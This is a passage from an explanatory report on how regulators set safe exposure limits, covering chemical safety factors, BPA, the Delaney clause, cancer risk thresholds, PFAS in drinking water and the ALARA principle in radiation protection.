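These estimates concern only the second factor of ten, and a cautious choice elsewhere in the calculation could make up for the shortfall. They also rest mainly on data from medicines, which may not resemble pesticides or packaging chemicals. Martin and colleagues accept that nobody can tell whether this makes the estimates too high or too low. They claim only that toxicologists never intended 100 as a worst case and that the evidence doesn't show it is one.

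### Whether multiplying tens is too cautious

Industry toxicologists have often replied that each factor of ten is already pessimistic, and that multiplying the two exaggerates the danger. Their arithmetic is sound if its assumptions hold. Suppose that each factor of ten is large enough for 95% of chemicals, that the typical chemical needs only about 3.2 in place of each ten, and that the logarithms of the factors needed follow normal distributions. If the two factors a chemical needs are unrelated, few chemicals will need a large value for both. A combined factor of about 51 then covers 95% of chemicals, and 100 covers 99%.

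But the data on metals and pesticides suggest that ten is closer to the typical gap between rats and people than to an extreme one. Martin and colleagues compared published estimates of how many chemicals need a factor above 100. These ranged from less than 5% to nearly 40%, depending heavily on the curve each analyst assumed. They preferred an analysis that used real data and corrected for body size, and from it they calculated that 15% to 20% of chemicals tested in rats would need a factor above 100. This calculation left out the most sensitive groups of people.

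The 1957 committee meant its hundredfold factor to allow for mixtures of additives that strengthen one another's effects. Toxicologists later divided the 100 into a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people, which left nothing for mixtures. In 1981 the UN's pesticide panel decided not to change its method to deal with them. Its reasons were that the possible combinations were unlimited and data were scarce, and it did not argue that 100 was large enough to cover mixtures.

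European scientific committees later held that if each chemical is safe, a mixture of chemicals that act in different ways should be safe too. That would follow if every ADI had no effect at all. But if 100 chemicals each independently harm 0.01% of people, together they harm about 1%. Chemicals that act in the same way can cause harm even when each is below its threshold. For example, ten doses that are each a fifth of the threshold add up to twice the threshold. Martin and colleagues report that in mammals the evidence favours adding doses in this way, even for chemicals that act differently. They recommend an extra safety factor for every chemical until regulators know more about what else people are exposed to. In 2020 the European Commission promised to assess how to add such a factor to its main chemicals law.

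### The benchmark dose

Changing the safety factor cannot correct a poor starting dose. Suppose three of ten animals fall ill at 30 mg/kg and none of ten untreated animals do. If the chemical had no effect, all three sick animals would be in the treated group about 10% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. The study can therefore report 30 mg/kg as a NOAEL. If 15 of 50 treated animals fall ill and none of 50 untreated animals do, the result is clearly significant and the NOAEL has to be lower. A manufacturer that tests fewer animals will therefore tend to get a higher limit.

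The benchmark dose removes this reward. The toxicologist chooses a size of effect, such as illness in 10% of animals, then fits a curve to the results and reads off the dose that causes it. The limit starts from the lower confidence bound on that dose, known as the BMDL. With the one-hit curve, both studies above give a best estimate of about 8.9 mg/kg for illness in 10% of animals. The lower 95% bound is about 3.4 mg/kg for the study with ten treated animals and 5.7 mg/kg for the one with 50, so the larger study now leads to the higher limit.

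The method also uses the results at every dose, and it can give a dose that the investigator did not test. In its 2022 guidance, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) prefers it to the NOAEL. Because several curves may fit equally well, EFSA recommends averaging them, with more weight for those that the data support better. EFSA also moved to Bayesian statistics, which can draw on earlier knowledge about a chemical or a type of experiment.

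A BMDL is acknowledged to be a dose that may do harm, so the regulator still has to divide it by a safety factor. If harm fell in proportion to the dose, a hundredth of a dose that made 10% of animals ill would still make one in a thousand ill. The benchmark dose method makes better use of the experimental data, but it adds no information about effects far below the tested doses.

### Stating who is protected

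In 2014 the WHO published a method that replaces the phrase "without appreciable risk" with numbers. The user specifies how large an effect matters, what fraction of people may suffer it, and what level of confidence is required. The result might be a dose at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of people would lose a tenth of their red blood cells.

The analyst replaces each fixed factor with a distribution. Past comparisons between rats and people, for example, give a typical ratio and a spread around it. The analyst combines these distributions with the uncertainty in the benchmark dose and takes the low end of the resulting range. A government that wants to protect all but one person in a thousand can see how much lower the dose must be. It can also see whether most of the uncertainty comes from the animal study, in which case a better experiment could reduce it, or from differences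 among people.

The method separates the decision about how many people to protect from the decision about how sure to be of protecting them, while the factor of 100 combines the two. But its estimates for rare, sensitive people depend on the assumed shape of the distribution of sensitivity. If some people have a slow form of an enzyme and the distribution therefore has two peaks, a single bell curve can badly underestimate how many people are at risk.

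### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers have used bisphenol A (BPA) for decades in hard plastics and in the linings of food cans, from which small amounts pass into food. EFSA has set a limit for it three times. (For contaminants and packaging chemicals, the ADI is called a tolerable daily intake.)

| Year | Starting dose, per kg of body weight a day | Divided by | Limit, per kg of body weight a day |
|---|---|---|---|
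| 2006 | 5 milligrams | 100 | 50 micrograms |
| 2015 | 609 micrograms | 150 | 4 micrograms |
| 2023 | 8.2 nanograms | 50 | 0.2 nanograms |

EFSA's last revision cut the limit 20,000-fold. A 60 kg adult could consume 240 micrograms a day under the 2015 limit and 12 nanograms under the 2023 one. The whole reduction came from a lower starting dose, as the uncertainty factor became smaller. EFSA had based the 2015 limit on kidney changes in mice, but it based the 2023 limit on a rise in one type of immune cell in mice, which appeared at far lower doses.

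EFSA knew in 2015 that BPA might affect the immune system, among others, and included an extra factor of 6 for such effects. If the 2023 assessment is right, that factor was thousands of times too small. The usual factors of 10 allow for people who are more sensitive than the test animals to a known effect, but not for effects that the chosen study did not measure.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the European Medicines Agency disputed the 2023 assessment, questioning whether a change in the number of immune cells amounts to harm. The German institute proposed 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's figure. The EPA's reference dose, set in 1988, is 50 micrograms, or 250,000 times EFSA's figure. These agencies disagree mainly about which effects in animals matter, so changing the uncertainty factor would not settle the dispute.

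EFSA estimated that people of all ages were consuming more BPA than the new limit allowed. In response, the European Union banned BPA in most materials that touch food. The ban took effect in January 2025, but manufacturers had until July 2026 to stop selling most single-use packaging made with BPA, and they have until January 2028 for some uses, including cans for fruit, vegetables and fish.

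## Limits for cancer-causing chemicals, from zero to one in a million

The hundredfold factor sets the limit well below a dose that did no visible harm, on the assumption that the harm threshold is near that dose. Many cancer researchers in the 1950s doubted that carcinogens have a threshold. If there is none, a hundredth of the dose still causes some tumours, and the factor can't be used to estimate how many. A regulator who accepts this reasoning can ban the chemical, or estimate the risk at low doses and decide how much of it to allow. American regulators have done both.

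### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress banned any food additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", as Open Casebook quotes the law. The ban is known as the Delaney clause, after Representative James Delaney of New York, who had led a long inquiry into chemicals in food. The officials who drafted the bill had asked only that manufacturers show an additive to be safe. Congress put similar clauses into its laws on colourings in 1960 and animal drugs in 1968.

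The clause takes no account of dose. It bans an additive that causes tumours only in rats fed thousands of times a person's usual intake, just as it bans a potent human carcinogen. This spared the FDA from estimating risks at low doses, which nobody in 1958 could do with any confidence. Scientists also knew of only a handful of carcinogens then, according to FDLI's *Food Additive Reform*, which discusses whether to repeal the clause.

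The ban became harder to maintain as the list of known carcinogens grew. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it caused bladder tumours in rats. The public protested, and Congress suspended the saccharin ban within the year. Toxicologists later concluded that the tumours came from a process specific to rats.

### Better instruments and the meaning of zero

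In 1958 chemists could not detect substances in food below about 50 parts per million, according to Richard Merrill, a law professor and former chief counsel of the FDA. Twenty years later they could detect parts per trillion, an improvement of up to 50 million times. Previously undetectable traces became evidence of a violation. Makers of plastic drink bottles argued that their improved bottles would release too little of a suspect chemical to detect, but the FDA's commissioner was not persuaded.

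The difficulty was greatest for animal drugs, because Congress had made an exception for them in 1962. Farmers could give cattle a carcinogenic drug, such as the growth hormone DES (diethylstilbestrol), if an approved test found "no residue" in the meat. As tests improved, meat that would once have passed could fail, even though it contained no more of the drug, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive the test must be. According to Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985), the FDA accepted a finding of "no residue" if the test could detect any amount that carried a cancer risk above one in a million.

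This left open what would happen if a better test found a smaller amount. The Justice Department advised in *Memorandum Opinion for the Assistant Administrator and General Counsel, Environmental Protection Agency* (1995) that the FDA could not call a residue of concern "no residue" just because the risk was insignificant. Courts had read the other clauses just as strictly. In 1987 a federal appeals court stopped the FDA from approving two dyes whose lifetime risks the agency put at no more than one in 9 million and one in 19 billion. In 1992 another court rejected the EPA's attempt to exempt pesticides with negligible risks, and four years later Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause. Michigan State University describes an exception that gives the FDA some room when a safe ingredient contains a carcinogenic impurity.

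### The virtually safe dose

Mantel and Bryan, two scientists at the National Cancer Institute, had proposed an alternative to a zero limit soon after Congress passed the clause. In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), they argued that nobody can find a safe dose without first naming a permissible risk, however small. They suggested one in 100 million as an example and admitted that any definition of "virtual safety" was arbitrary.

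No experiment can observe a risk that small, so they extrapolated from high doses and made each step cautious. They began with the highest true tumour rate consistent with the experiment at 99% confidence. They then assumed a probit curve, in which sensitivity follows a bell curve, and gave it a shallow slope of one standard deviation per tenfold change in dose. On a shallow curve, risk falls slowly with dose, which leads to a lower limit. The virtually safe dose was the dose at which the curve reached a risk of one in 100 million.

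If none of 100 animals develops a tumour, for example, the true rate could still be 4.5%, and the virtually safe dose is about 1/8,300 of the tested dose. If none of 1,000 animals does, the virtually safe dose rises to about 1/1,000 of the tested dose. A manufacturer therefore gains by running a larger test. *Estimating 'safe' levels, a hazardous undertaking* gives this incentive as a reason to apply the same method to all chemicals, because a harsher rule for those with clear evidence of causing cancer discourages anyone from looking for such evidence.

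Weil (1972) rejected extrapolation from dose-response curves. The slope of a curve varies with the strain, sex, age and diet of the animals, and Weil found that extrapolation was highly inaccurate even close to the middle of the curve, where experimenters have the most data. He preferred to divide the lowest dose that caused cancer by a large safety factor, such as 5,000. If that lowest dose gave tumours to 10% of the animals, a 5,000th of it would carry a risk of one in 50,000 assuming risk is proportional to dose, and about one in 3 million on Mantel and Bryan's curve. Regulators who use Weil's factor don't have to choose between the curves, but they also can't tell the public how much risk remains.

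### From one in 100 million to one in a million

In 1973 the FDA proposed using Mantel and Bryan's method, with their risk limit of one in 100 million, for drug residues in meat. Its final rule of 1977 allowed a risk of one in a million, which the agency considered "of insignificant public health concern", as quoted in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*. In 1979, after a court sent the rule back, the FDA proposed replacing the method's probit curve with a straight line.

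The straight line is easy to work through. Suppose a dose of 5 mg/kg a day gives tumours to 10% of animals, over and above the tumours that untreated animals develop. A line from that point down to zero has a slope of

0.10 / 5 = 0.02 per mg/kg a day

and it reaches one in a million at

0.000001 / 0.02 = 0.00005 mg/kg a day

For a 70 kg adult, that is 3.5 micrograms a day, a hundred-thousandth of the dose that gave tumours to 10% of the animals. Applying the hundredfold factor to that dose would give a limit a thousand times higher.

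The choice of curve can affect the permitted dose more than the choice of risk. The table shows the fraction of the 10% dose that each combination of curve and risk would permit, leaving aside the allowance for small experiments.

| Curve | Risk of one in 100 million | Risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan's | 1/21,000 | 1/3,000 |
| Straight line | 1/10,000,000 | 1/100,000 |

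In this example, when the FDA accepted a hundred times the risk in 1977, the permitted dose rose only sevenfold. Using the straight line of 1979 then cut that dose about 34-fold. A limit of one in a million on the straight line is therefore almost five times stricter than one in 100 million on the older curve, so the risk figure alone is a poor guide to how cautious a limit is.

Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) supplied the main theoretical argument for the straight line. People develop cancer without the chemical, and the chemical may simply add to whatever process is already causing it. Let b be the dose of the chemical that would have the same effect as that existing process. If the risk from a total dose x is F(x), a further dose d adds

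F(b + d) − F(b)

For small d, the added risk is very nearly proportional to d under almost any smooth curve. If F(x) = x², which bends sharply near zero, the added risk is 2bd + d². When d is a hundredth of b, the second term is only half a percent of the first. For this curve, a straight line drawn from zero added dose to the dose that doubles the spontaneous cancer rate would overstate the risk at very low doses by only about a fifth.

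The argument assumes that the chemical adds to an existing process. That assumption fails in people for the effect saccharin has in rats. The argument also gives only the shape of the curve, so regulators still have to estimate its steepness, usually from animal studies.

### Where one in a million came from

In *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), toxicologist Kathryn Kelly reports that she asked the federal officials who used the one-in-a-million figure where it came from, and none could document its origin. The FDA's notices from the 1970s show when the agency adopted the figure, but they contain no derivation. Econlib's *Risk and Safety* traces the standard to the FDA's search for a number essentially equivalent to zero.

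In its 1977 rule, the FDA defended its choice by noting that the average American had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in a motor accident each year. Over 70 years that comes to about 1 in 57, roughly 17,500 times the lifetime cancer risk that the agency proposed to accept. The comparison shows that one in a million is small, but it would show the same for one in 100,000. Drivers also benefit from the risk they take, while a person who eats a residue usually does not.

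The size of the exposed population matters too. If all 340 million Americans took in a chemical at a dose that carried a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, about 340 would develop cancer from it over their lifetimes, or five a year. If only a few thousand people near a factory did, there would probably be no cases. Science can help estimate these numbers, but it can't determine which of them is acceptable.

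Agencies have not applied the one-in-a-million figure consistently. The National Academies list emissions that the EPA accepted in the 1980s at estimated risks of 3 in 1,000, including those from zinc-oxide plants and some lead smelters. Today one in a million is a target for air pollution, and the actual risk often exceeds it. ProPublica reports that official estimates put the average American's cancer risk from formaldehyde in outdoor air at 20 times that level, or 77 times if they include a certain blood cancer. EPA scientists left that cancer out because they disagreed about how certain the estimate of its risk was.

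### The benzene ruling

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in air to 1. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so the limit should be the lowest that industry could feasibly meet. It did not estimate how many deaths the change would prevent.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four of the five that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA must show a significant risk at the existing limit before it can impose a lower one. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol vapour significant. He left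 the agency to decide where in the millionfold range between them a risk becomes significant.

Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. Stevens had partly anticipated this objection, writing that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. The ruling therefore allowed OSHA to rely on extrapolation from high doses in court, and in practice required it to do so.

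OSHA did the calculation and in 1987 set the same limit of 1 part per million that it had sought nine years earlier. It published rough estimates that, over a 45-year working life, benzene would kill 95 of every thousand workers exposed at the limit then in force and 10 at the new one. Even the new limit left ten times the risk that Stevens had suggested a reasonable person might find significant. OSHA did not set a lower limit because it did not think industry could meet one.

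### Separating the estimate from the decision

By then agencies' calculations involved many choices that looked scientific but were partly political, such as which curve to draw. Congress asked for advice, and in 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, recommended that agencies distinguish clearly between risk assessment and risk management. In assessment, scientists identify a hazard, estimate its dose-response relationship, measure people's exposure and combine the results to describe the risk. In management, officials decide what to do about the risk, weighing cost, law and public opinion.

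The committee thought the first part would always involve some judgement, because assessors have to make assumptions where data run out. It wanted agencies to write these assumptions down in advance as general guidelines, so that nobody could choose them case by case to reach a preferred answer. It advised against moving assessment to a separate institution. The EPA published its first set of guidelines in 1986.

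The EPA's usual assumption for carcinogens became that risk falls in a straight line with dose, reaching zero only at zero dose. Its 2005 guidelines also recognise nonlinear carcinogens, for which assessors may look for a harm threshold if they have good evidence of how the tumours arise. Without that evidence, assessors keep the straight-line assumption. This default is a decision to risk too much protection rather than too little, so the boundary the committee drew has never been quite as clear in practice as in its diagram.

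### Red No. 3

The Delaney clause is still in force. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, after a petition from consumer groups. The dye causes thyroid tumours in male rats at high doses. The FDA said this happens through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in people, and that the evidence did not support claims that the dye in food is dangerous. But under the clause, the tumours in rats were enough to require the ban. *Costly branding rethink* (Hyslop, 2026) reports that the ban on its use in food takes effect on 15 January 2027. Makers of medicines have another year to comply.

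The FDA (2026) applied the clause again on 9 November, when it revoked approval of methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in laboratory animals, in inks for marking fruit and vegetables. It also withdrew approval that day for using methylene chloride and two other solvents to make three food colours, but did so because manufacturers had already abandoned those uses. Consumer groups complained that technicalities could still let carcinogens into food (Zimmerman, 2026, *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*).

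The Red No. 3 decision is hard to defend on the evidence about people. The argument for the Delaney Clause is that it is predictable, easy to apply and difficult for industry to contest, and that a food dye has too little benefit to justify even a doubtful risk. That argument is much weaker for a substance that people need.

### PFOA and PFOS in drinking water

PFOA and PFOS belong to the PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals that have spread into water supplies across the United States. A ban would not remove what is already there. Federal law requires the EPA to set a health goal for a drinking water contaminant, at which it expects no harm, and then an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible, considering cost. In April 2024 the agency classed both chemicals as likely human carcinogens and set their goals at zero and the limit for each at 4 parts per trillion.

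The limit of 4 parts per trillion is the lowest concentration that laboratories across the country can measure reliably, and water companies can reach it with existing filters. It does not mark a level at which the danger changes. In 2022 the EPA had issued provisional health advice of 0.004 parts per trillion for PFOA, based on effects on the immune system. That level was a thousand times lower and far below what any utility could have measured. A limit of this kind reflects what engineers and chemists can achieve, so meeting it does not show that the water is harmless.

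The EPA did identify levels it considered safe for three related chemicals, and it set both the goal and the limit for each at 10 parts per trillion. It also limited mixtures of these three and a fourth chemical by dividing each one's concentration by its safe level and adding up the results.

The PFOA and PFOS limits have so far remained in place after a change of government. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026), announced on 18 May, would keep both limits but let water systems ask for two more years, until 2031, to meet them. A second proposal would remove the limits on the other chemicals and on mixtures. Neither proposal was final on 21 November, according to *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026).

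The law forbids the EPA to weaken a drinking-water limit once it has validly set one, which may be why the agency has challenged how the PFAS rule was made. In 2025 it told a federal appeals court that the previous administration had skipped a required round of public comment, and asked the judges to strike out the four parts of the rule that the agency no longer supports. The judges declined without a full hearing. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records that the court heard the case on 18 September 2026, and lists no ruling.

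### Proposed departures from the straight line

In December 2025 the EPA issued a draft assessment of formaldehyde that drops the straight-line model of risk and assumes a harm threshold. The draft nearly doubles the concentration the agency considers safe to breathe. An EPA spokesperson told ProPublica that the previous assessment, finished by the Biden administration in January 2025, used flawed analyses. Critics replied that the science had not changed. The EPA had considered and rejected the threshold approach a few years before, and the National Academies had supported the rejection. Two of the officials now in charge had worked for the chemical industry's main trade group, and one of them had urged the EPA to adopt a threshold while at the group.

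Formaldehyde is a real test of the theory because the human body makes it. If the body's own formaldehyde causes some cancers, any more of it adds to an existing process, and Crump and colleagues' argument implies that risk rises in a straight line with dose. Critics of the EPA's older methods complain that they produce "safe" levels far below what occurs naturally in the body. Such levels do sound absurd, but the chemical's natural presence doesn't settle the main question of whether the body's own formaldehyde causes cancer.

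The EPA has also changed who makes such choices. For 40 years a central programme, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), estimated the toxicity of chemicals for the whole agency. In a memorandum of 27 April 2026, the agency gave that work to the offices that write the rules (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026, *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment*). It argued that IRIS piled one cautious assumption on another and ignored differences between laws. The move makes the 1983 committee's advice harder to follow, because an office that wants a particular limit can now choose the uncertainty factors and the curve that lead to it. It does not directly contradict that advice, since the committee had not asked for a separate institution. Targ and colleagues expect that different offices may end up with different standards.

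The straight line remains the general rule. The memorandum contains no new method, and the formaldehyde document came out as a draft. But BakenRa and Lasher (2026), in *EPA ignores major health risks from common flame retardant*, object that a June 2026 draft on the flame retardant TBBPA also assumes a safe level. In *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), a brief from October, the campaign group NRDC predicts that if the change for formaldehyde succeeds, hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, will be next.

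## Keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, 1959 to 1977

Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), a worker who receives 49 mSv in a year is within the 1958 limit of 50 mSv, yet has almost the same added risk as one who receives 51. If the employer could cut that dose to 10 mSv by moving a valve, the limit alone would give no reason to do it. The ICRP therefore added a duty to keep even doses within the limit "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The commission took almost twenty years to settle the wording and work out how to judge when a dose was low enough.

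### From "possible" to "reasonably achievable"

In 1950 the commission had urged people to reduce exposures "to the lowest possible level". Taken literally, that would require endless reductions, because another sheet of lead can always be added. During the 1950s "practicable" began to replace "possible", and from 1959 the commission emphasised it, according to *The "As Low As Reasonably Achievable" (ALARA) principle* (2019). In its 1965 recommendations, the commission changed the phrase to "readily achievable" and told users to take economic and social considerations into account. A 1973 report favoured "reasonably", which became official in 1977. American regulators made the change in their rules slightly sooner, in 1975–76, according to the Health Physics Society.

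These words set different tests. A measure can be practicable for an engineer and still cost far more than it is worth, while "readily" might excuse an employer from anything difficult. "Reasonably" requires comparing a measure's benefits with its costs. The 1973 report, ICRP's *Implications of Commission recommendations that doses be kept as low as readily achievable*, set the stopping point where further reductions in harm matter less than the effort of achieving them.

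### Justification, optimisation and limitation

The 1977 recommendations made ALARA the second of three rules. Justification comes first: nobody should introduce a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it does more good than harm. The X-ray machines that shoe shops once used to fit children's shoes fail this test however good their shielding. Optimisation is the ALARA duty itself. Limitation means that no individual's dose may exceed the limit, even if a higher dose would be worthwhile for everyone taken together. (The limits do not apply to patients, who receive the benefit of their own exposure.)

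The commission expressed the first two rules in a simple equation:

B = V − (P + X + Y)

B is the net benefit of a practice and V its gross benefit. P is the basic cost of production, X the cost of protection, and Y the cost of the harm from the remaining radiation. A practice is justified if B is greater than zero. Once someone has decided to go ahead, V and P are largely fixed, so the best protection minimizes X + Y.

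To estimate Y, the analyst adds up the doses of everyone exposed. The total is the collective dose, which specialists measure in person-rem or person-sieverts. Ten people who each receive 2 rem have a collective dose of 20 person-rem. If S is the collective dose and α is the price of one person-rem, then

Y = α × S

and an employer should keep buying protection as long as the next measure costs less than α for each person-rem it avoids.

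This calculation also shows why the third rule, the limit on individual doses, is necessary. A repair has the same collective dose of 20 person-rem whether four people receive 5 rem each or forty receive half a rem each. Without the limit, an employer could give a few people most of the risk.

### The price of a person-rem

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, had to choose a value for α in 1975, when it wrote rules on routine releases from power plants. According to the NRC's 2022 reassessment, the studies mentioned in the record valued a person-rem at between $10 and $980. The commissioners found no consensus and adopted an interim value of $1,000, higher than in any of those studies. Ten years later the staff used the same $1,000 to cover property damage outside the plant as well as harm to health.

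Since 1995 the agency has calculated the price from two other numbers. One is the value of a statistical life, which represents what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $900 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, for example, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. The other is the risk of harm per rem. In 1995 the calculation was

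$3 million × 0.00073 = $2,190

which the agency rounded to $2,000. With newer estimates it became

$9 million × 0.00058 = $5,220

or $5,200 after rounding, in 2014 dollars. Most of the increase since 1975 is inflation, since $1,000 in 1975 had the buying power of about $4,400 in 2014. The rule on routine releases still contained the interim $1,000 in 2022.

Suppose twenty people maintain a pump and each receives half a rem a year, a tenth of the American limit. Over ten years their collective dose is 100 person-rem. Each layer of shielding costs $15,000, lasts ten years and halves the remaining dose.

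| Layer | Dose avoided, person-rem | Value at $1,000 per person-rem | Value at $5,200 per person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | $50,000 | $260,000 |
| Second | 25 | $25,000 | $130,000 |
| Third | 12.5 | $12,500 | $65,000 |
| Fourth | 6.25 | $6,250 | $32,500 |
| Fifth | 3.1 | $3,125 | $16,250 |
| Sixth | 1.6 | $1,563 | $8,125 |

At $1,000 the employer should buy two layers of shielding, because the third costs $15,000 and is worth only $12,500. At $5,200 the employer should buy five. At either price, the employer has a duty to add shielding even though the workplace already complied with the limit without any. Each layer avoids half as much dose as the one before, so doubling or halving the price α changes the answer by only about one layer.

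### Why the calculation needs a straight line

A single price for every person-rem makes sense only if every person-rem does the same expected harm. That is true under LNT, so the employer doesn't need to know how much radiation the workers received in earlier jobs.

If risk rose with the square of the dose instead, cutting someone's dose from 10 units to 9 would remove 19 units of harm (100 − 81), while cutting it from 2 to 1 would remove only 3. The price of a person-rem would then have to depend on who received it. If there were a threshold at 100 mSv, all the shielding in the example would prevent no harm, since each worker receives only 50 mSv in ten years without it. LNT gave regulators no safe limit, but it made it much easier to calculate how much protection to provide below the limit they set.

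But it could not supply the value of α. Hendee and Edwards (1986), in *ALARA and an integrated approach to radiation protection*, describe setting limits as a judgement that balances risks, the costs of protection and the benefits of using radiation. The ICRP also wrote in 1990 that its aim "cannot be achieved on the basis of scientific concepts alone".

### The comparison with safe industries

The commission still needed a reason for the limit itself. In 1977 it compared radiation work with industries that people generally regarded as safe, where accidents killed no more than about one worker in 10,000 a year. It then estimated the risk of fatal cancer at about 0.01 per sievert, a fifth of the present figure. A worker who received the full 50 mSv would therefore add

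0.05 Sv × 0.01 per Sv = 0.0005

or five in 10,000 for each year of work, which is five times the rate in the safe industries. But where employers enforced the limit, the average dose was usually about a tenth of it, or 5 mSv. At that dose the added risk was only half of one in 10,000.

The comparison therefore supported the limit only if most workers stayed far below it, which ALARA was supposed to ensure. The NRC, which largely adopted the 1977 system in 1991, says its worker limit makes the risk of fatal cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in industries without radiation. With the 1977 coefficient, that fairly describes the average worker's risk, but not the risk of someone who receives the maximum dose every year.

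Comparing radiation work with mining or construction would have justified a higher limit, because those industries killed several times as many workers per head as the safe industries. A worker killed in an accident also usually loses more years of life than one who dies of a cancer that appears decades later, so counting deaths alone probably made radiation look worse by comparison. The comparison with safe industries was the best argument for the limit, but it came almost twenty years after the limit was set. The best argument for the hundredfold factor for chemicals also came after the factor itself.

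### Gross disproportion in Britain

British law developed a related test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The law required the mine's owners to make such roads secure unless doing so was not "reasonably practicable". In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith said that applying this test meant weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owners could refuse a precaution only if they showed a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

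Parliament wrote "so far as is reasonably practicable" into its general workplace safety law in 1974, and British regulators apply the test to radiation along with other hazards. The test is stricter than the ICRP's equation, under which an employer stops adding protection as soon as the cost exceeds the benefit. In the shielding example, at $1,000 per person-rem, the third layer costs 1.2 times what it is worth. Few people would call that grossly disproportionate, so a British employer would probably have to buy it.

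The courts have never said what ratio counts as gross. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, the parties discussed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. With a factor of 3, the employer would also buy the fourth layer, which costs 2.4 times its value, but not the fifth, which costs 4.8 times its value. The margin favours the worker when the estimates of risk are uncertain, but someone still has to choose its size.

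### What happened to workers' doses

Among American reactor workers with a measurable dose, the average fell from a little under 1 rem in 1973 to roughly a tenth of that by the 2010s. An average can fall because a company spreads the same work among more people, so the collective dose is a better measure. It fell from nearly 800 person-rem per reactor in 1980 to under 100 in the 2010s. The 1980 figure was unusually high because the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had led to extensive modifications inside existing plants.

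Workers at the US Department of Energy's sites, which include nuclear weapons plants, now receive even less. According to DOE's *2024 Summary*, only 19% of monitored workers had a measurable dose in 2024. Those who did received an average of 0.5 mSv, which is 1% of the 5-rem limit and about a sixth of what an average American receives from natural sources in a year.

The American limit stayed at 5 rem a year throughout, so a tighter limit cannot explain the decline. It is harder to say how much ALARA contributed. Reactor operators also learned to keep radioactive deposits out of their pipes and to finish maintenance faster, which saves money as well as reducing exposure. The NRC notes that power companies often value an avoided person-rem above the official price because of labour costs and staff shortages. Replacing a skilled welder who is close to the annual limit is expensive, so an employer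 would want to avoid it even without a duty to keep doses low.

### Adding up very small doses

Suppose a radiation source gave each of 340 million Americans 0.01 mSv, roughly one day's dose from nature. The collective dose would be 340,000 person-rem. At the modern risk coefficient, LNT predicts about 170 deaths, and at $5,200 per person-rem, preventing them would justify spending nearly $1.8 billion. No study could detect those deaths among the roughly 600,000 Americans who die of cancer each year.

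Defenders of collective dose can reply that spreading a risk thinly does not remove it. If regulators ignored all trivial doses, a thousand companies could each add one. But the ICRP itself accepted much of the objection in 2007, when it advised against calculating deaths from trivial exposures of large populations. It still kept collective dose as a tool for comparing ways to protect a particular group of workers.

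That restriction makes the tool more reasonable but doesn't remove the uncertainty. For the twenty workers at the pump, LNT predicts 0.05 deaths from ten years without shielding, or about one chance in twenty that the radiation will kill one of them. Nobody could detect that effect either, but the workers' doses are larger and closer to those that researchers have studied, and the employer can identify the people who would benefit. American rules on reactor releases use a cruder boundary. When a company decides whether to buy more equipment, it must count the doses of people within 50 miles of the plant, although LNT also predicts a risk from doses farther away.

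### Whether "reasonable" has an end

The other common complaint is that ALARA doesn't define when an employer can stop reducing doses. In a proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC writes that companies and inspectors have often applied its standards "without a reasonable stopping point". The amount that nuclear companies will spend to avoid a person-rem varies widely, and is generally far more than the dollar value the NRC itself assigns to avoiding one.

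The same agency had defended ALARA in 2021, when it rejected petitions to abolish it. It said then that compliance depended on whether a company had taken reasonable measures, not on whether doses were at an absolute minimum. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, takes a similar view. In *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), he told Nuclear News that he approves of the principle at its core but that people have "consistently misinterpreted" it.

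The 1977 method does have a stopping point, at the last measure that costs less than α per person-rem. That point moves when equipment becomes cheaper or society puts a higher value on safety, as it should. But the general American duty requires "every reasonable effort" and does not bind inspectors or companies to the official price, so an employer who stops at that point can't be sure that an inspector will agree. A binding price would answer most of this complaint, but the NRC has instead proposed to drop ALARA and keep the dose limits, as McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

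## Revised atomic-bomb survivor estimates and tighter dose limits, 1980 to 2007

When the ICRP compared radiation work with safe industries in 1977, it put the risk of fatal cancer at about 1% per sievert. By 1990 it had raised that figure to 5% for a whole population and cut its recommended limit for workers. Most of the new evidence came from survivors of the atomic bombs of August 1945.

### The Life Span Study

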